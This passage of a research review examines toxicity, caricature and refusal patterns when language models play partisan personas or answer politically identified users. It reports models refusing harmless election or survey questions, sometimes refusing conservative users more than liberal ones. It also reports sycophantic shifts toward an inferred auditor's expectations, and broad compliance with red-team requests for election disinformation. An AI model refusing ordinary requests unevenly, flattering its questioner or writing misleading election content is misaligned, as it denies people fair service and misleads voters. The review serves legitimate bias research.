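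The researchers told each chatbot to speak like the persona and reply to a remark in one sentence. They used 2,500 remarks to test for offensive language. To test for toxicity, they used 1,000 phrases that Perspective had scored above 0.8, and counted a reply as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. They also ran a classifier of "regard", meaning the respect a text shows for people. Finally, they counted positive replies to toxic remarks, which they treated as agreement. The table shows the share of replies that failed each test, with the liberal persona first and the conservative one second.

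| Model | Offensive | Toxic | Low regard | Positive reply to a toxic remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.4% / 4.3% | 1.6% / 1.4% | 35.4% / 41.8% | 16.4% / 11.4% |
| Alpaca | 4.6% / 5.4% | 23.3% / 24.4% | 30.6% / 55.5% | 44.6% / 21.2% |
| Vicuna | 2.7% / 3.1% | 19.8% / 19.9% | 41.2% / 43.2% | 13.2% / 11.8% |
| Blender | 18.2% / 18.6% | 4.6% / 4.3% | 11.9% / 22.4% | 28.6% / 18.2% |

None of the four shows any sign of a toxicity gap. With 1,000 phrases, chance typically moves the difference between two personas by about half a percentage point for ChatGPT and two points for Alpaca, so the experiment could have missed a small gap in Alpaca but not a large one. Both ideologies made ChatGPT less toxic than it was without a persona, when 8.2 per cent of its replies to the same phrases were toxic. Perhaps the label prompted it to write about political principles instead of joining in with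 the abuse.

The conservative persona has worse regard scores but, in the last column, seems to go along with toxic remarks less often. Both results could arise if chatbots write more negatively in that persona, because the regard classifier would then find less respect in their replies and the sentiment classifier would find fewer positive ones. Perspective did not find more abuse, but negative writing need not be abusive. Wan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would also account for why the same model, Vicuna, has the smallest difference on both measures.

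Other ideologies made ChatGPT more toxic than liberalism and conservatism did. Its replies were toxic 3.8 per cent of the time when it played a populist, 4.4 per cent when it played a nationalist and 7.7 per cent when it played a fascist. Törnberg and Chueri found the same order among real politicians, so the choice of right-wing label affects toxicity in personas too.

Toxicity also varied among the named Democrats. ChatGPT's replies were toxic 10.0 per cent of the time when it played Lyndon Johnson but only 3.7 per cent when it played Hubert Humphrey, his vice-president. The rates for John Kennedy, Barbara Jordan and Shirley Chisholm fell in between. The 6.3-point gap between Johnson and Humphrey is more than 30 times the difference between the liberal and conservative personas.

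A model can also interpret a label differently from how the researcher intended. ChatGPT's most toxic persona by far, at 54 per cent, was "sewer". Wan and colleagues had listed it as a profession, meaning a person who sews, but ChatGPT apparently interpreted it as a drain. Political labels can cause the same problem less visibly. "Liberalism" means support for free markets in much of Europe and nearly the opposite in American politics, and Wan and colleagues tested only one wording of each ideology.

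### Partisan personas as readers

In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked personas to react to other people's messages rather than write their own. They told six small open models to act as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and rate how likely they were to endorse a text, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The texts were 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set used one of four persuasion techniques: slogans, name-calling, loaded language, or appeals to fear or prejudice.

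| Text | Typical user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without the techniques | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Tweets with them | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News without the techniques | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News with them | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

The two partisan personas rated ordinary tweets almost equally. When the tweets used techniques such as name-calling and loaded language, the left-leaning persona's rating fell by almost a point and the right-leaning persona's did not change. The difference was smaller in the news passages, but in the same direction. This is the clearest asymmetry in these persona experiments. Name-calling and loaded language are also close to what a toxicity classifier detects.

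The cause could be the opinions in the tweets rather than their style. The tweets with slogans and insults make different claims from the tweets without them, and a right-leaning persona might endorse them because of those claims. In the news passages, some of the right-leaning persona's largest increases were for border security and immigration arrests, which gives this explanation some support. Rewriting each message with and without the insults, and producing versions that attack each side, would separate style from content.

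The format may also have exaggerated the contrast. Antelmi and colleagues forced the models to reply with a number, so the models couldn't refuse or object to part of a message. They set the temperature to 0.01, so each model almost always gave its most likely rating. They tested only models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. Without ratings from real left-leaning and right-leaning people, it's unclear whether a one-point difference is a caricature or an accurate imitation.

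A persona that endorses abusive posts could still write politely, but its tolerance of abuse would matter if a platform used it to moderate posts.

### Left and right in Bengali

Most persona experiments use American labels, or at least English-language ones. Das, Ahmed and Guha (2025), in *Auditing Political Bias in Text Generation by GPT-4*, worked in Bengali, whose speakers live mainly in Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o respond to 2,235 political posts from Reddit, Quora and Politics Stack Exchange in 200 to 300 words each. It responded first as a Bengali, and then as a left-wing or right-wing, Muslim or Hindu, and Bangladeshi or Indian one.

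A second model turned each response into a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Suppose A is the list for the plain Bengali persona, B for the left-wing one, C for the right-wing one and D for another, such as the Muslim one. Subtracting A from B, C or D gives the shift that the added label produces. If D − A points in nearly the same direction as B − A, the Muslim label changed the text in much the same way as the left-wing label did.

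The plain persona's responses were significantly closer to the left-wing ones than to the right-wing ones. Das and colleagues interpret this as a left-leaning bias, but it could also mean that GPT-4o changed its vocabulary more when told to be right-wing. The method measures how different two texts are without identifying what differs, so using more slogans or religious phrases would by itself move the right-wing responses further from the plain ones.

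Among the religious and national personas, only the Muslim one shifted consistently in one political direction, to the left. One reason may be that "right-wing" is ambiguous in Bengali politics. Muslims are the majority in Bangladesh and a minority in India, and a right-wing Bengali could be an Islamist in Bangladesh or a Hindu nationalist in India. The prompt did not specify which, and GPT-4o may have defaulted to the Hindu nationalist meaning.

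Das and colleagues show that political personas change Bengali text, but they did not measure toxicity. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) assigned personas to Chinese models, but it studied stereotypes and safeguards. Few studies have measured whether toxicity differs between political personas outside the United States.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of Republican and Democratic personas on a model released in 2026. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) tested newer models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B), but it varied personality instead of party. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports relatively low toxicity in most models, both open and proprietary. If that holds for partisan personas, the scores of 0.25 and 0.27 are probably too high for current models,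 and any gap between the parties may have shrunk too. But low average toxicity could also hide a gap, for instance if a model refused to be rude when playing a member of one party but not the other.

Recent work on political positions shows that persona results are sensitive to the prompt. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), longer descriptions usually moved a persona further from the model's default position than a short label did, at least in larger models. Reminding a model that it was completing a political test moved most results slightly towards the centre. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) varied the apparent identity of the person asking in tests of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One partisan cue moved the models' answers about 13 times as far as presenting the asker as an ordinary American. When a model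 plays an angry Republican, its output might therefore reflect what the researcher appears to expect.

The two personas could still differ in tone. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the conservative persona in Llama 3.1 8B associated "hard" with "good" (an alignment of 0.29, where 0 means unrelated), while the liberal persona did not (0.02). The changes that the two personas caused were similar across all eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This association might make a persona's language harsher, or it might affect only the views it expresses on crime and defence.

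Repeating the experiment would take few resources. It would need well over a hundred current politicians from each party, requests about both the opposing party and neutral subjects, and an average over all replies as well as the worst one. The statistical test would treat each politician as one observation. This could establish whether a model is ruder when it plays Republicans than when it plays Democrats. Finding out whether the model exaggerated would require a comparison with real people, like the one by Nudo and colleagues, in which personas and the users they imitated replied to the same tweets.

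## Simulated partisans compared with real people

Deshpande and colleagues had no human baseline for their personas, because there is no way to know what Richard Nixon, for example, would have written about 123 countries, jobs and hobbies. When a model plays an ordinary living person, researchers can compare its output with what that person wrote and check whether it exaggerates one party's supporters more than the other's.

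### Replies to the same tweets

Nudo and colleagues made the closest comparison of this kind for toxicity. They chose 1,186 users, each with at least 50 earlier tweets, from a public collection of 21 million interactions on X during the 2024 US presidential election. They gave six models the tweets that these users had replied to and asked for a reply of at most 100 characters in each user's place. The resulting dataset has about 3,900 human replies and nearly as many from each model under each prompt. The six were a small and a large model from each of three developers: Google (Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

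The short prompt gave only the user's political leaning. The long one gave the username, biography and 30 past tweets, so the model had to infer the leaning. About 5 per cent of the real replies were toxic. All six models rarely wrote anything toxic with the short prompt but did so more often with the long one, and both Google models then exceeded the human rate.

The same model can therefore be too polite or too rude, depending on how much of a person's writing it sees. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' suggestion that the exaggeration comes from training rather than prompt design. They propose that pretraining gives extra weight to slogans and other striking partisan words, but the pretraining penalty is lowest when a model uses such words exactly as often as people do. They also did not test any base models. The long prompt's instruction to use the biography and tweets as a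 guide to tone and priorities may have caused some of the exaggeration, since real users answering a tweet aren't trying to sound like their own biographies.

One published example shows how a model can imitate a type of person without following the conversation. A tweet scolded people who refused to vote for Biden, and a real user replied with a warning against voting for him. Gemma, playing that user, began with "Exactly!" and then called Biden "a menace", so it agreed with the tweet while attacking its point.

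### Ruder than the user's own tweets

Nudo and colleagues also compared each reply with the 30 tweets in the prompt. For a reply with toxicity t, the percentile is

P(t) = (number of the 30 tweets that score t or less) / 30

Suppose 18 of a user's tweets score below 0.10, nine score between 0.10 and 0.25, two score about 0.45 and one scores 0.80. A simulated reply scoring 0.30 is at least as toxic as 27 of the 30, so it is at the 90th percentile. A reply scoring 0.85 is at the 100th. For a very mild user whose tweets all score below 0.05, a reply scoring 0.06 is also at the 100th percentile, although hardly anyone would find it offensive. The measure shows whether a model is ruder than the person it imitates, but not by how much.

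If a model's replies had the same distribution of toxicity as the user's tweets, half of them would score above the 50th percentile and only about one in 31 would be at the 100th, where a reply is at least as toxic as anything in the prompt. Nearly all the models tended to score above the 50th percentile, especially the larger ones, and most were a little more toxic than the user. The Google models' replies were spread fairly evenly, except for a sharp peak at the 100th percentile.

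However, the 30 tweets may not be a fair baseline. Singh and colleagues cite Çetinkaya and colleagues (2025), who found that in 2020 both Democratic and Republican accounts on Twitter were more toxic when replying to the other side than to their own. If the 30 tweets included many friendly replies, a user's real reply to a provocative political tweet would also tend to rank above the middle for toxicity. The paper gives percentiles only for the models. Calculating them for the real replies too would show how much of the overshoot is exaggeration.

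### Are right-leaning users caricatured more?

The paper's introduction reports "a consistent tendency to caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones". The paper gives little evidence for this. The researchers charted toxicity by party, but in the text they give no numbers for it and do not say which party's users the models made more toxic.

Their supplementary data let readers compare ideology and style. A classifier labelled a reply Democratic or Republican only if it explicitly supported that party or its candidates. The table shows the results for the long prompt, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

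| Replies written by | Democratic | Neutral | Republican | Democratic replies with a hashtag | Republican replies with a hashtag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42% | 36% | 22% | 13% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 | 62% | 18% | 20% | 32% | 28% |
| Mistral, large | 61% | 13% | 26% | 51% | 44% |
| Mistral, small | 65% | 7% | 27% | 82% | 74% |
| DeepSeek, large | 63% | 8% | 29% | 71% | 60% |
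| DeepSeek, small | 60% | 13% | 27% | 66% | 58% |

All six models wrote at least twice as many Democratic replies as the real users, and fewer Republican ones. Much of the Democratic increase may come from Democrats who never mentioned a party or candidate in their real replies but did in their simulated ones. Making people's loyalties more explicit is still a form of caricature, and here it affected the Democratic side more. When most models played Republican users with the short prompt, they were also less consistently partisan than real Republicans.

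The evidence on style is mixed. Every model used hashtags in a larger share of its Democratic replies than of its Republican ones. But in the large DeepSeek model's output, the researchers found that individual hashtags were overused slightly more in Republican replies. Some hashtags, including #MAGA, appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often as in real tweets. The rainbow emoji, which the researchers associate with progressive views, appeared nearly 20 times as often.

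The choice of hashtags therefore provides some support for the claimed asymmetry, but the published ideology counts provide none, and no toxicity figures are given. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* already cites the asymmetry as evidence that models are more likely to caricature right-leaning users. That may still be true. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports that conservative posts were the most toxic on Chirper, a social network of AI agents, but those agents have no human counterparts to compare them with.

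### A simulated right-wing forum

Comparing whole communities can reveal errors that an average hides. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues simulated the technology forum of Voat, a Reddit-like site whose users leaned towards the far right. They ran 30 simulations of 30 days each and compared them with 30 real periods of the same length. The agents used a version of a Mistral model without the usual restrictions on offensive text. All the agents leaned right of centre, and each had a set level of toxicity, which for 95 per cent of them was "no" or "absolutely no" toxicity.

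The simulated forum was still more toxic than the real one, with a mean score of 0.143 against 0.119. These scores come from a classifier trained on the ToxiGen dataset, so they are not comparable with Perspective scores. Simulated opening posts averaged 0.116, nearly four times the real figure of 0.031, while simulated comments averaged 0.161, below the real figure of about 0.20. These two errors partly cancel out, so the overall mean understates both.

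The researchers then changed the personas in shorter, ten-day runs. Neutral personas lowered mean toxicity by 46.7 per cent, but removing only the politics made little difference. Something else in the personas, perhaps the toxicity settings, must have caused most of the extra hostility. So when a study finds a right-wing persona to be toxic, the political label may not be the cause. The simulation had no left-wing personas, so it can't show whether they would have behaved differently.

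### Exaggerating what each party believes

A psychological theory offers one explanation for political caricature. People who use the representativeness heuristic judge a group by what distinguishes it from other groups, even when few of its members have that trait. Red hair seems typical of Irish people because about 10 per cent of them have it, compared with less than 2 per cent of the world's population, yet nine out of ten Irish people don't have it. The more representative a trait is of group X compared with group Y, the higher this ratio:

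R = P(trait | X) / P(trait | Y)

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether models make the same error about American parties. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey. Respondents had placed themselves, and where they thought each party stood, on scales such as one from government health insurance (1) to private insurance (7). The researchers asked six models to place the parties on the same scales.

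They measured exaggeration with a number, γ (gamma), defined by

guess for Republicans = Republican average + γ × (Republican average − Democratic average)

A γ of 0 means the guess matches the average position of real Republicans. If Republicans average 4.6 and Democrats 3.4, the average γ of human guesses, 0.44, would put Republicans at 5.1. GPT-4's 0.89 would put them at 5.7, and the 1.66 of GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro would put them at 6.6, close to the end of the scale. All six models exaggerated more than people did on average, though the amount varied a lot between questions.

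Some of this may not be error. Survey respondents gave their own positions, but the guesses were about "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party", and a party's leaders and platform can be more extreme than its average voter. It is fairer to compare the models' guesses with people's guesses, because both were answering the same question.

Jeoung and colleagues calculated how strongly each party's most distinctive answers pulled the models' guesses away from its members' real average. The pull was stronger for Democrats in all six models on the ANES questions, and in five of the six on a separate questionnaire about moral values. The variation between questions was again large, so this is weak evidence of a bias against Democrats, but it doesn't support the claim that models stereotype Republicans more.

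Warnings like those that help people avoid the heuristic also helped some models. The researchers used an index that rises when a model exaggerates a party's most distinctive answer far beyond its real frequency. On the ANES questions, GPT-4 scored 115 without a warning, 27 when the prompt explained the heuristic, and 25 when the model also revised its first answer. Survey respondents scored 18. The smaller Llama 3 8B scored 11 without a warning and 17 when the prompt explained the heuristic.

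These results are about positions, so they show exaggerated ideological polarisation and not a toxicity gap.

### Exaggerating how much the parties dislike each other

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* measured affective polarisation using personas built from ANES respondents. Each persona rated both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). When the prompt included every persona detail, the gap between personas' ratings of their own party and the other party was on average 15 points larger than the gap among real people. Removing the lines about whom the persona loved and hated brought the gap down to the human level.

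This correction did not carry over to other questions. With the full prompt, every Democratic persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona said the same of Democrats. Removing the love and hate lines had almost no effect on these judgements. They softened only when the researchers also removed the statement of party. A simulation can therefore match real people on one measure of hostility and still exaggerate their hostility on another.

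With the full prompt, Democratic and Republican personas had equally extreme preferences for their own side. After the researchers removed the lines about hatred, party and past vote, 46 per cent of Democratic personas but only 22 per cent of Republican ones said they would follow a member of the other party on social media. The simulated Republicans' greater reluctance looks realistic compared with Twitter in 2012, when 33 per cent of liberals followed conservatives and 20 per cent of conservatives followed liberals. But a later field experiment on Twitter found that Democrats and Republicans preferred their own side equally, so whether the model is biased depends on which baseline is right.

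### Hostility after a balanced briefing

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether simulated partisans' feelings about the other party change as real people's do. They used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters discussed policy. Participants answered the same questions before and after receiving balanced briefings. Five questions measured hostility, for example by asking whether supporters of the other party ("those people") didn't know enough. Wali and Tayyab gave matching personas the same briefings and questions.

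| | Change in hostility on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

The real participants became slightly less hostile after the briefing. Three models' personas softened five to seven times as much, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and GPT-5.1's became more hostile. On two of the questions, however, GPT-5.1's personas had started out less hostile than the real participants, averaging 4.75 and 4.47 compared with 5.97 and 7.67. A rise of half a point would still leave the personas less hostile than the participants were before the briefing.

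Wali and Tayyab describe the reversal as symmetric because GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile in both parties, by 0.37 for Democrats and 0.41 for Republicans. Real Democrats, however, had become less hostile by only 0.07 and real Republicans by 0.37. GPT-5.1's error relative to real people was therefore larger for Republicans (0.78) than for Democrats (0.44).

Zero change is also a poor baseline for this test, because adding any long text to the prompt apparently changes the answers. When the researchers replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in people who had attended the event. Relative to this result, the political content raised GPT-5.1's hostility by 1.25 points and lowered Gemini's by 0.61.

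A further test replaced "those people" in the questions with the name of a party. GPT-5.1's personas became more critical of the other party (+0.24) and less critical of their own (−1.09). Gemini's became less critical of the other party (−0.34) and more critical of their own (+0.42). The researchers conclude that GPT-5.1 defaults to a stereotype of partisans who hate their opponents, and Gemini to one of partisans who favour their own side.

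The description fits GPT-5.1 but not Gemini. Most of the questions are criticisms, so a higher score for one's own party means a worse opinion of it. Unless the researchers reversed the scale for this test, Gemini's personas became more critical of their own party, the opposite of favouritism. The models clearly differ, but Gemini seems to tend towards even-handedness rather than a second partisan stereotype.

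The comparison with real people is also imperfect because the human participants met in moderated small groups and questioned experts, while the personas only read briefings. When the researchers added simulated discussion, GPT-5.1's increase in hostility shrank from 0.50 to 0.17. Talking to opponents may have reduced the real participants' hostility more than the briefings did.

### What long backstories add

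Some simulated partisans have come close to real ones. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) used base models and gave each persona a life story instead of a party label. A base model wrote each story by answering up to ten open-ended interview questions, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or turned into computer code. The researchers then matched the stories to real survey respondents by party, age, education and other traits.

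They compared the personas with respondents to a Pew Research Center survey in which Democrats and Republicans had rated each other's morality, intelligence and similar qualities. The "hostility gap" is the difference between the ratings a party gets from its own members and from its opponents. Dividing the gap by the spread of the answers gives Cohen's d, which, for the same gap, is larger when people within a group answer alike. The table gives the figure for Democrats first.

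| | Hostility gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 1.63 / 1.61 | 2.21 / 2.26 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, list of traits only | 0.69 / 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, long backstory | 1.26 / 1.32 | 1.36 / 1.51 |
| GPT-4o, with backstory and expert analysis | 1.26 / 1.49 | 3.63 / 3.76 |

With only a list of traits, this base model produced partisans who disliked each other less than half as much as real ones do. The backstories removed much of this difference. GPT-4o, a post-trained model, came closest to real people on the average gap, but its answers varied only about half as much as theirs, and it rarely gave extreme ratings.

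GPT-4o did worse at simulating what partisans think their opponents think of them. Real partisans overestimate how harshly the other side judges them. GPT-4o's personas underestimated this for one of the two parties, and Llama 3.1 70B's did so for both when given only a short description. With backstories, Llama's personas overestimated it, as real partisans do.

Kang and colleagues varied the backstories for one model, Mistral Small. Longer stories and a larger collection to choose from each brought its answers closer to people's. Rejecting inconsistent stories reduced the difference between simulated and human answers by 41 per cent for Democrats and 54 per cent for Republicans. With all five base models, the best simulations still matched the distribution of Republicans' answers less closely than that of Democrats'.

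### Sharing money with the other party

Researchers use economic games to see how people treat political opponents, as well as surveys to learn what people say about them. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with a stranger. In a trust game, the experimenter triples whatever the person sends, and the stranger decides how much to return. If people give more to strangers from their own party than to strangers from the other party, the difference measures their favouritism.

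Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, repeated four such experiments with base models and backstories. One addition to the prompts stated the year of the original experiment, and another reminded the model of the persona's identity and filtered out implausible responses. The table shows how much more money players gave to their own party, averaged over Democrats and Republicans, with Mistral Small as the model.

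| Experiment | Real people | Backstory only | Backstory, year and consistency checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.40 | 1.14 | 2.38 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.12 | 1.75 |

With backstories alone, the personas were too generous to their opponents. The additions brought three of the four averages almost exactly into line with those of real people. The human results were published before these models were released, so the models might have learned something about them in pretraining. That seems unlikely to fully explain the match, because naming the year without the consistency checks sometimes made it worse.

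In simulations of the 2014 dictator game, short descriptions distorted the parties unequally and made Republicans look less partisan than they are. Real Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side by almost the same amount (0.66 and 0.65). Across three models and three kinds of short description, simulated Republicans favoured theirs by only 0.11 to 0.30, while simulated Democrats ranged from 0.26 to 1.66. With backstories, the figures were 0.58 to 0.73 for Republicans and 0.70 to 0.86 for Democrats.

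The instructions also had a large effect on favouritism. Researchers had attributed the much stronger favouritism in the 2019 dictator game to growing partisanship since 2014. Moon and colleagues simulated every combination of year, participants and instructions. Changing the year from 2014 to 2019 raised favouritism by 0.40, but switching to the 2019 instructions raised it by 1.18. Those instructions ended with a reminder, in bold, of the other player's party. The simulation can't prove that real people reacted in the same way, but the change in instructions is a plausible alternative explanation that researchers could test on people.

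### Variety or randomness?

Real partisans hold a mixture of views, so a simulation in which everyone follows the party line looks more realistic when some of the answers are random. Backstories may sometimes help only by adding this randomness. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* checked for this by measuring how consistently the same persona answered the same question twice.

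When personas were given only a demographic and political profile, their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the gap between the parties was more than twice the human gap, and the variation within each party was less than half the human variation. Backstories, a higher temperature and instructions to be diverse all weakened the correlations. But with the post-trained model Qwen3.8-27B, these methods left the personas only 33 to 59 per cent as consistent as real people whom researchers had questioned twice, ten days apart. When the researchers adjusted the personas to answer more consistently, the reduction in correlation disappeared.

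This doesn't refute the results with base models. Kang and colleagues found that backstories made simulated partisans more hostile to each other, whereas random answers would have had the opposite effect. Randomness could still explain some of the closer match to real people in how widely answers varied.

The same paper's remedy was to give each persona fixed differences from its party. For example, one Republican persona might rarely follow politics, care a lot about security and be somewhat more liberal on climate than other Republicans. After the researchers adjusted the answers to match survey totals for each party, Qwen's personas were 95 per cent as consistent as people, and their opinions fitted together more realistically than those of equally consistent personas with backstories. The improvement was only partial for GPT-6.1-Sol.

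## Tests of targets, refusals and moderation decisions

A model can treat the two parties unequally even when it isn't role-playing a member of either. Researchers have tested for this by changing whom a request is about or who seems to be making it. Few of them scored toxicity, so the evidence is mostly about what models refuse and flag.

### Swapping only the political side

Many of these tests use paired prompts that differ only in the political side, such as "Write a rude limerick about a Democratic senator" and "Write a rude limerick about a Republican senator". If a model consistently writes one and refuses the other, rudeness can't be the reason, because both requests are equally rude.

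Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, used an early version of this design. They asked ChatGPT for 100 notable American political figures and put the names into fixed sentences, such as requests for a poem praising or criticising the person. Changing one name or group could turn an answer into a refusal. In an example unrelated to parties, ChatGPT told a joke about men but refused to tell one about women.

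The two halves of a pair have to be comparable. One of the fixed sentences asked whether to tear down a statue of the person. People do argue about this for some historical figures, but it is an odd question about a serving senator, so a difference in the answers wouldn't show much about political bias.

A paired test that changes both the party and the vocabulary can't show which of them the model reacted to. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in each side's terms, for example "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven downloadable models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones.

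Only the pairs in which a model treats the two versions differently can show which party it favours. Suppose a researcher runs 200 pairs, and the model answers both versions of 150 and refuses both versions of 20. In the other 30, it refuses only the Republican version 20 times and only the Democratic version 10 times. The refusal rates are then 20 per cent for Republican versions and 15 per cent for Democratic ones. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the model had no preference, each of those 30 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in ten.

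The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. Reuter and Schulze sorted 1,706 of ChatGPT's replies by hand and found that 346 were outright refusals, 215 answered a more acceptable question instead, and 85 lectured the user, disowned the answer or disputed the question. The refusal rate is 20 per cent if only outright refusals count, and 38 per cent if all three groups do. If a model refuses outright when asked about one party and changes the subject when asked about the other, the bias will appear in the narrow count but not in the broad one.

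There is little evidence about how much abuse a model writes about each party. Dutta and colleagues elicited abuse of Democrats and Republicans in 2023, but their results don't show which party the models treated worse, because their systematic comparison covered only religions, nationalities and ethnic groups. Two of the models they tried, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, withstood their attempts to elicit abuse.

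### Right-wing voices and Labour targets

The clearest partisan pattern in refusals comes from Britain. Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, gave 13 models 2,200 requests for election material that could mislead voters. Half concerned voting rules, and most of the rest were for the same four claims about 50 members of parliament (MPs), including 20 from Labour and 20 from the Conservatives. For social media posts, the researchers requested every claim in a left-wing and a right-wing voice.

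Most models usually complied. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10 per cent of the requests in any part of the test. All three refused far more often when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the claim was about a Labour MP than about a Conservative one. Requests about women were refused more often than requests about men, and the average refusal rate was highest for Labour women and lowest for Conservative men.

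The models therefore refused "left-wing" requests less often when asked to speak for the left. They refused more often when asked to spread claims about left-wing politicians, and both tendencies favour the left.

Requests in which the right-wing voice attacked a Labour MP might account for part of both results. This remains possible because Williams and colleagues gave the rates for voices and MPs separately. It can't be the whole explanation, because the models also refused the right-wing voice more often in the requests about voting rules, which didn't mention any MP.

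These refusals reveal little about toxicity, because much of the requested text was bland and a false claim about a polling date can be polite. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused to answer some harmless questions about elections. Their successors already behaved differently. Llama 3, released less than a year after Llama 2, refused much less often.

### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested whether a model answers the same question for users with different politics. They gave the models short user descriptions covering 2,700 combinations of ideology, race, gender, age and education, and asked questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. The models had to answer on a five-point scale. The table shows the share of questions that three models refused at the first attempt.

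| Model | Conservative user | Ideologically neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

All three models refused conservatives more often than liberals, but their refusal rates for neutral users suggest different reasons. Llama 3.1 refused conservatives about as often as neutral users, and liberals less often. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 refused both political groups more often than neutral users, and conservatives most often. Stating any ideology may have made it more likely to refuse, with a larger effect for conservatives.

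Not all language models behaved this way. Most of the other downloadable models refused less than 1 per cent of the questions. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, refused 2.4 per cent, and its refusal rates for different ideologies differed by at most five percentage points.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also seemed to treat both groups evenly at first, but it often wrote an overview of the issue without giving a rating. After repeated attempts, 47 per cent of the questions from conservative users and 37 per cent of those from liberal users still had no usable answer. As with ChatGPT in 2023, counting only explicit refusals would have missed most of the difference.

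Refusal rates also varied with the user's race. Llama 3.1 refused Indigenous users 43 per cent of the time and every other racial group between 25 and 31 per cent of the time, a wider spread than the one for ideology. The subject of the question made an even larger difference. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72 per cent of the questions about abortion and 4.5 per cent of those about Gaza.

The model was asked for its own rating on a contested issue, and a developer may want it to keep out of such disputes, so a refusal here isn't a sign of hostility. That would justify refusing everyone, but not refusing conservatives while answering liberals who asked the same thing.

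### What refusals do to a toxicity average

Scoring polite refusals as answers lowers the average toxicity for a political side. Leaving them out can also create a false gap between sides, because a model probably refuses the harshest requests most often. The average for the side with more refusals then covers milder requests.

In an invented example, a researcher makes the same 100 requests in a Democratic voice and in a Republican one. Half are mild and half are harsh. Whichever voice it uses, the model's answers score 0.2 for mild requests and 0.6 for harsh ones. It answers everything as a Democrat, which gives an average of 0.40. As a Republican it refuses 40 of the 50 harsh requests, so the average of the remaining 60 answers is

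(50 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6) / 60 ≈ 0.27

The model now looks less toxic as a Republican, although it was never more polite in that voice when it answered.

One remedy is to compare only the 60 requests that the model answered in both voices. Both averages are then 0.27, so the false gap disappears. However, most of these requests are mild, so the comparison can't reveal a gap that exists only in harsh ones.

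The researcher can also calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. If all 40 had scored 0, the Republican average would be 0.16, and if all had scored 1, it would be 0.56. The Democratic average of 0.40 lies between these limits, so the researcher can't tell which voice is more toxic without making assumptions about the missing answers. ChatGPT left roughly a third of the requests to its personas of American politicians unanswered, which is a lot of missing text when the gap between the parties is only 0.02.

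Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran both checks on their own results, which measured how far a model's opinions moved towards the user's on a five-point scale. For Llama 4 Scout, the difference between answers to liberal and conservative users was 1.12 points, or 1.08 when they included only questions answered for both. The limits were 0.77 and 1.43, so the missing answers could not have reversed the result. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the difference was 0.62 points, or 0.58 with matching, but the limits were −0.05 and 1.15. This effect is probably real, since only a very unlikely set of missing answers would cancel it, but refusals made it much less certain than the effect for Llama 4 Scout.

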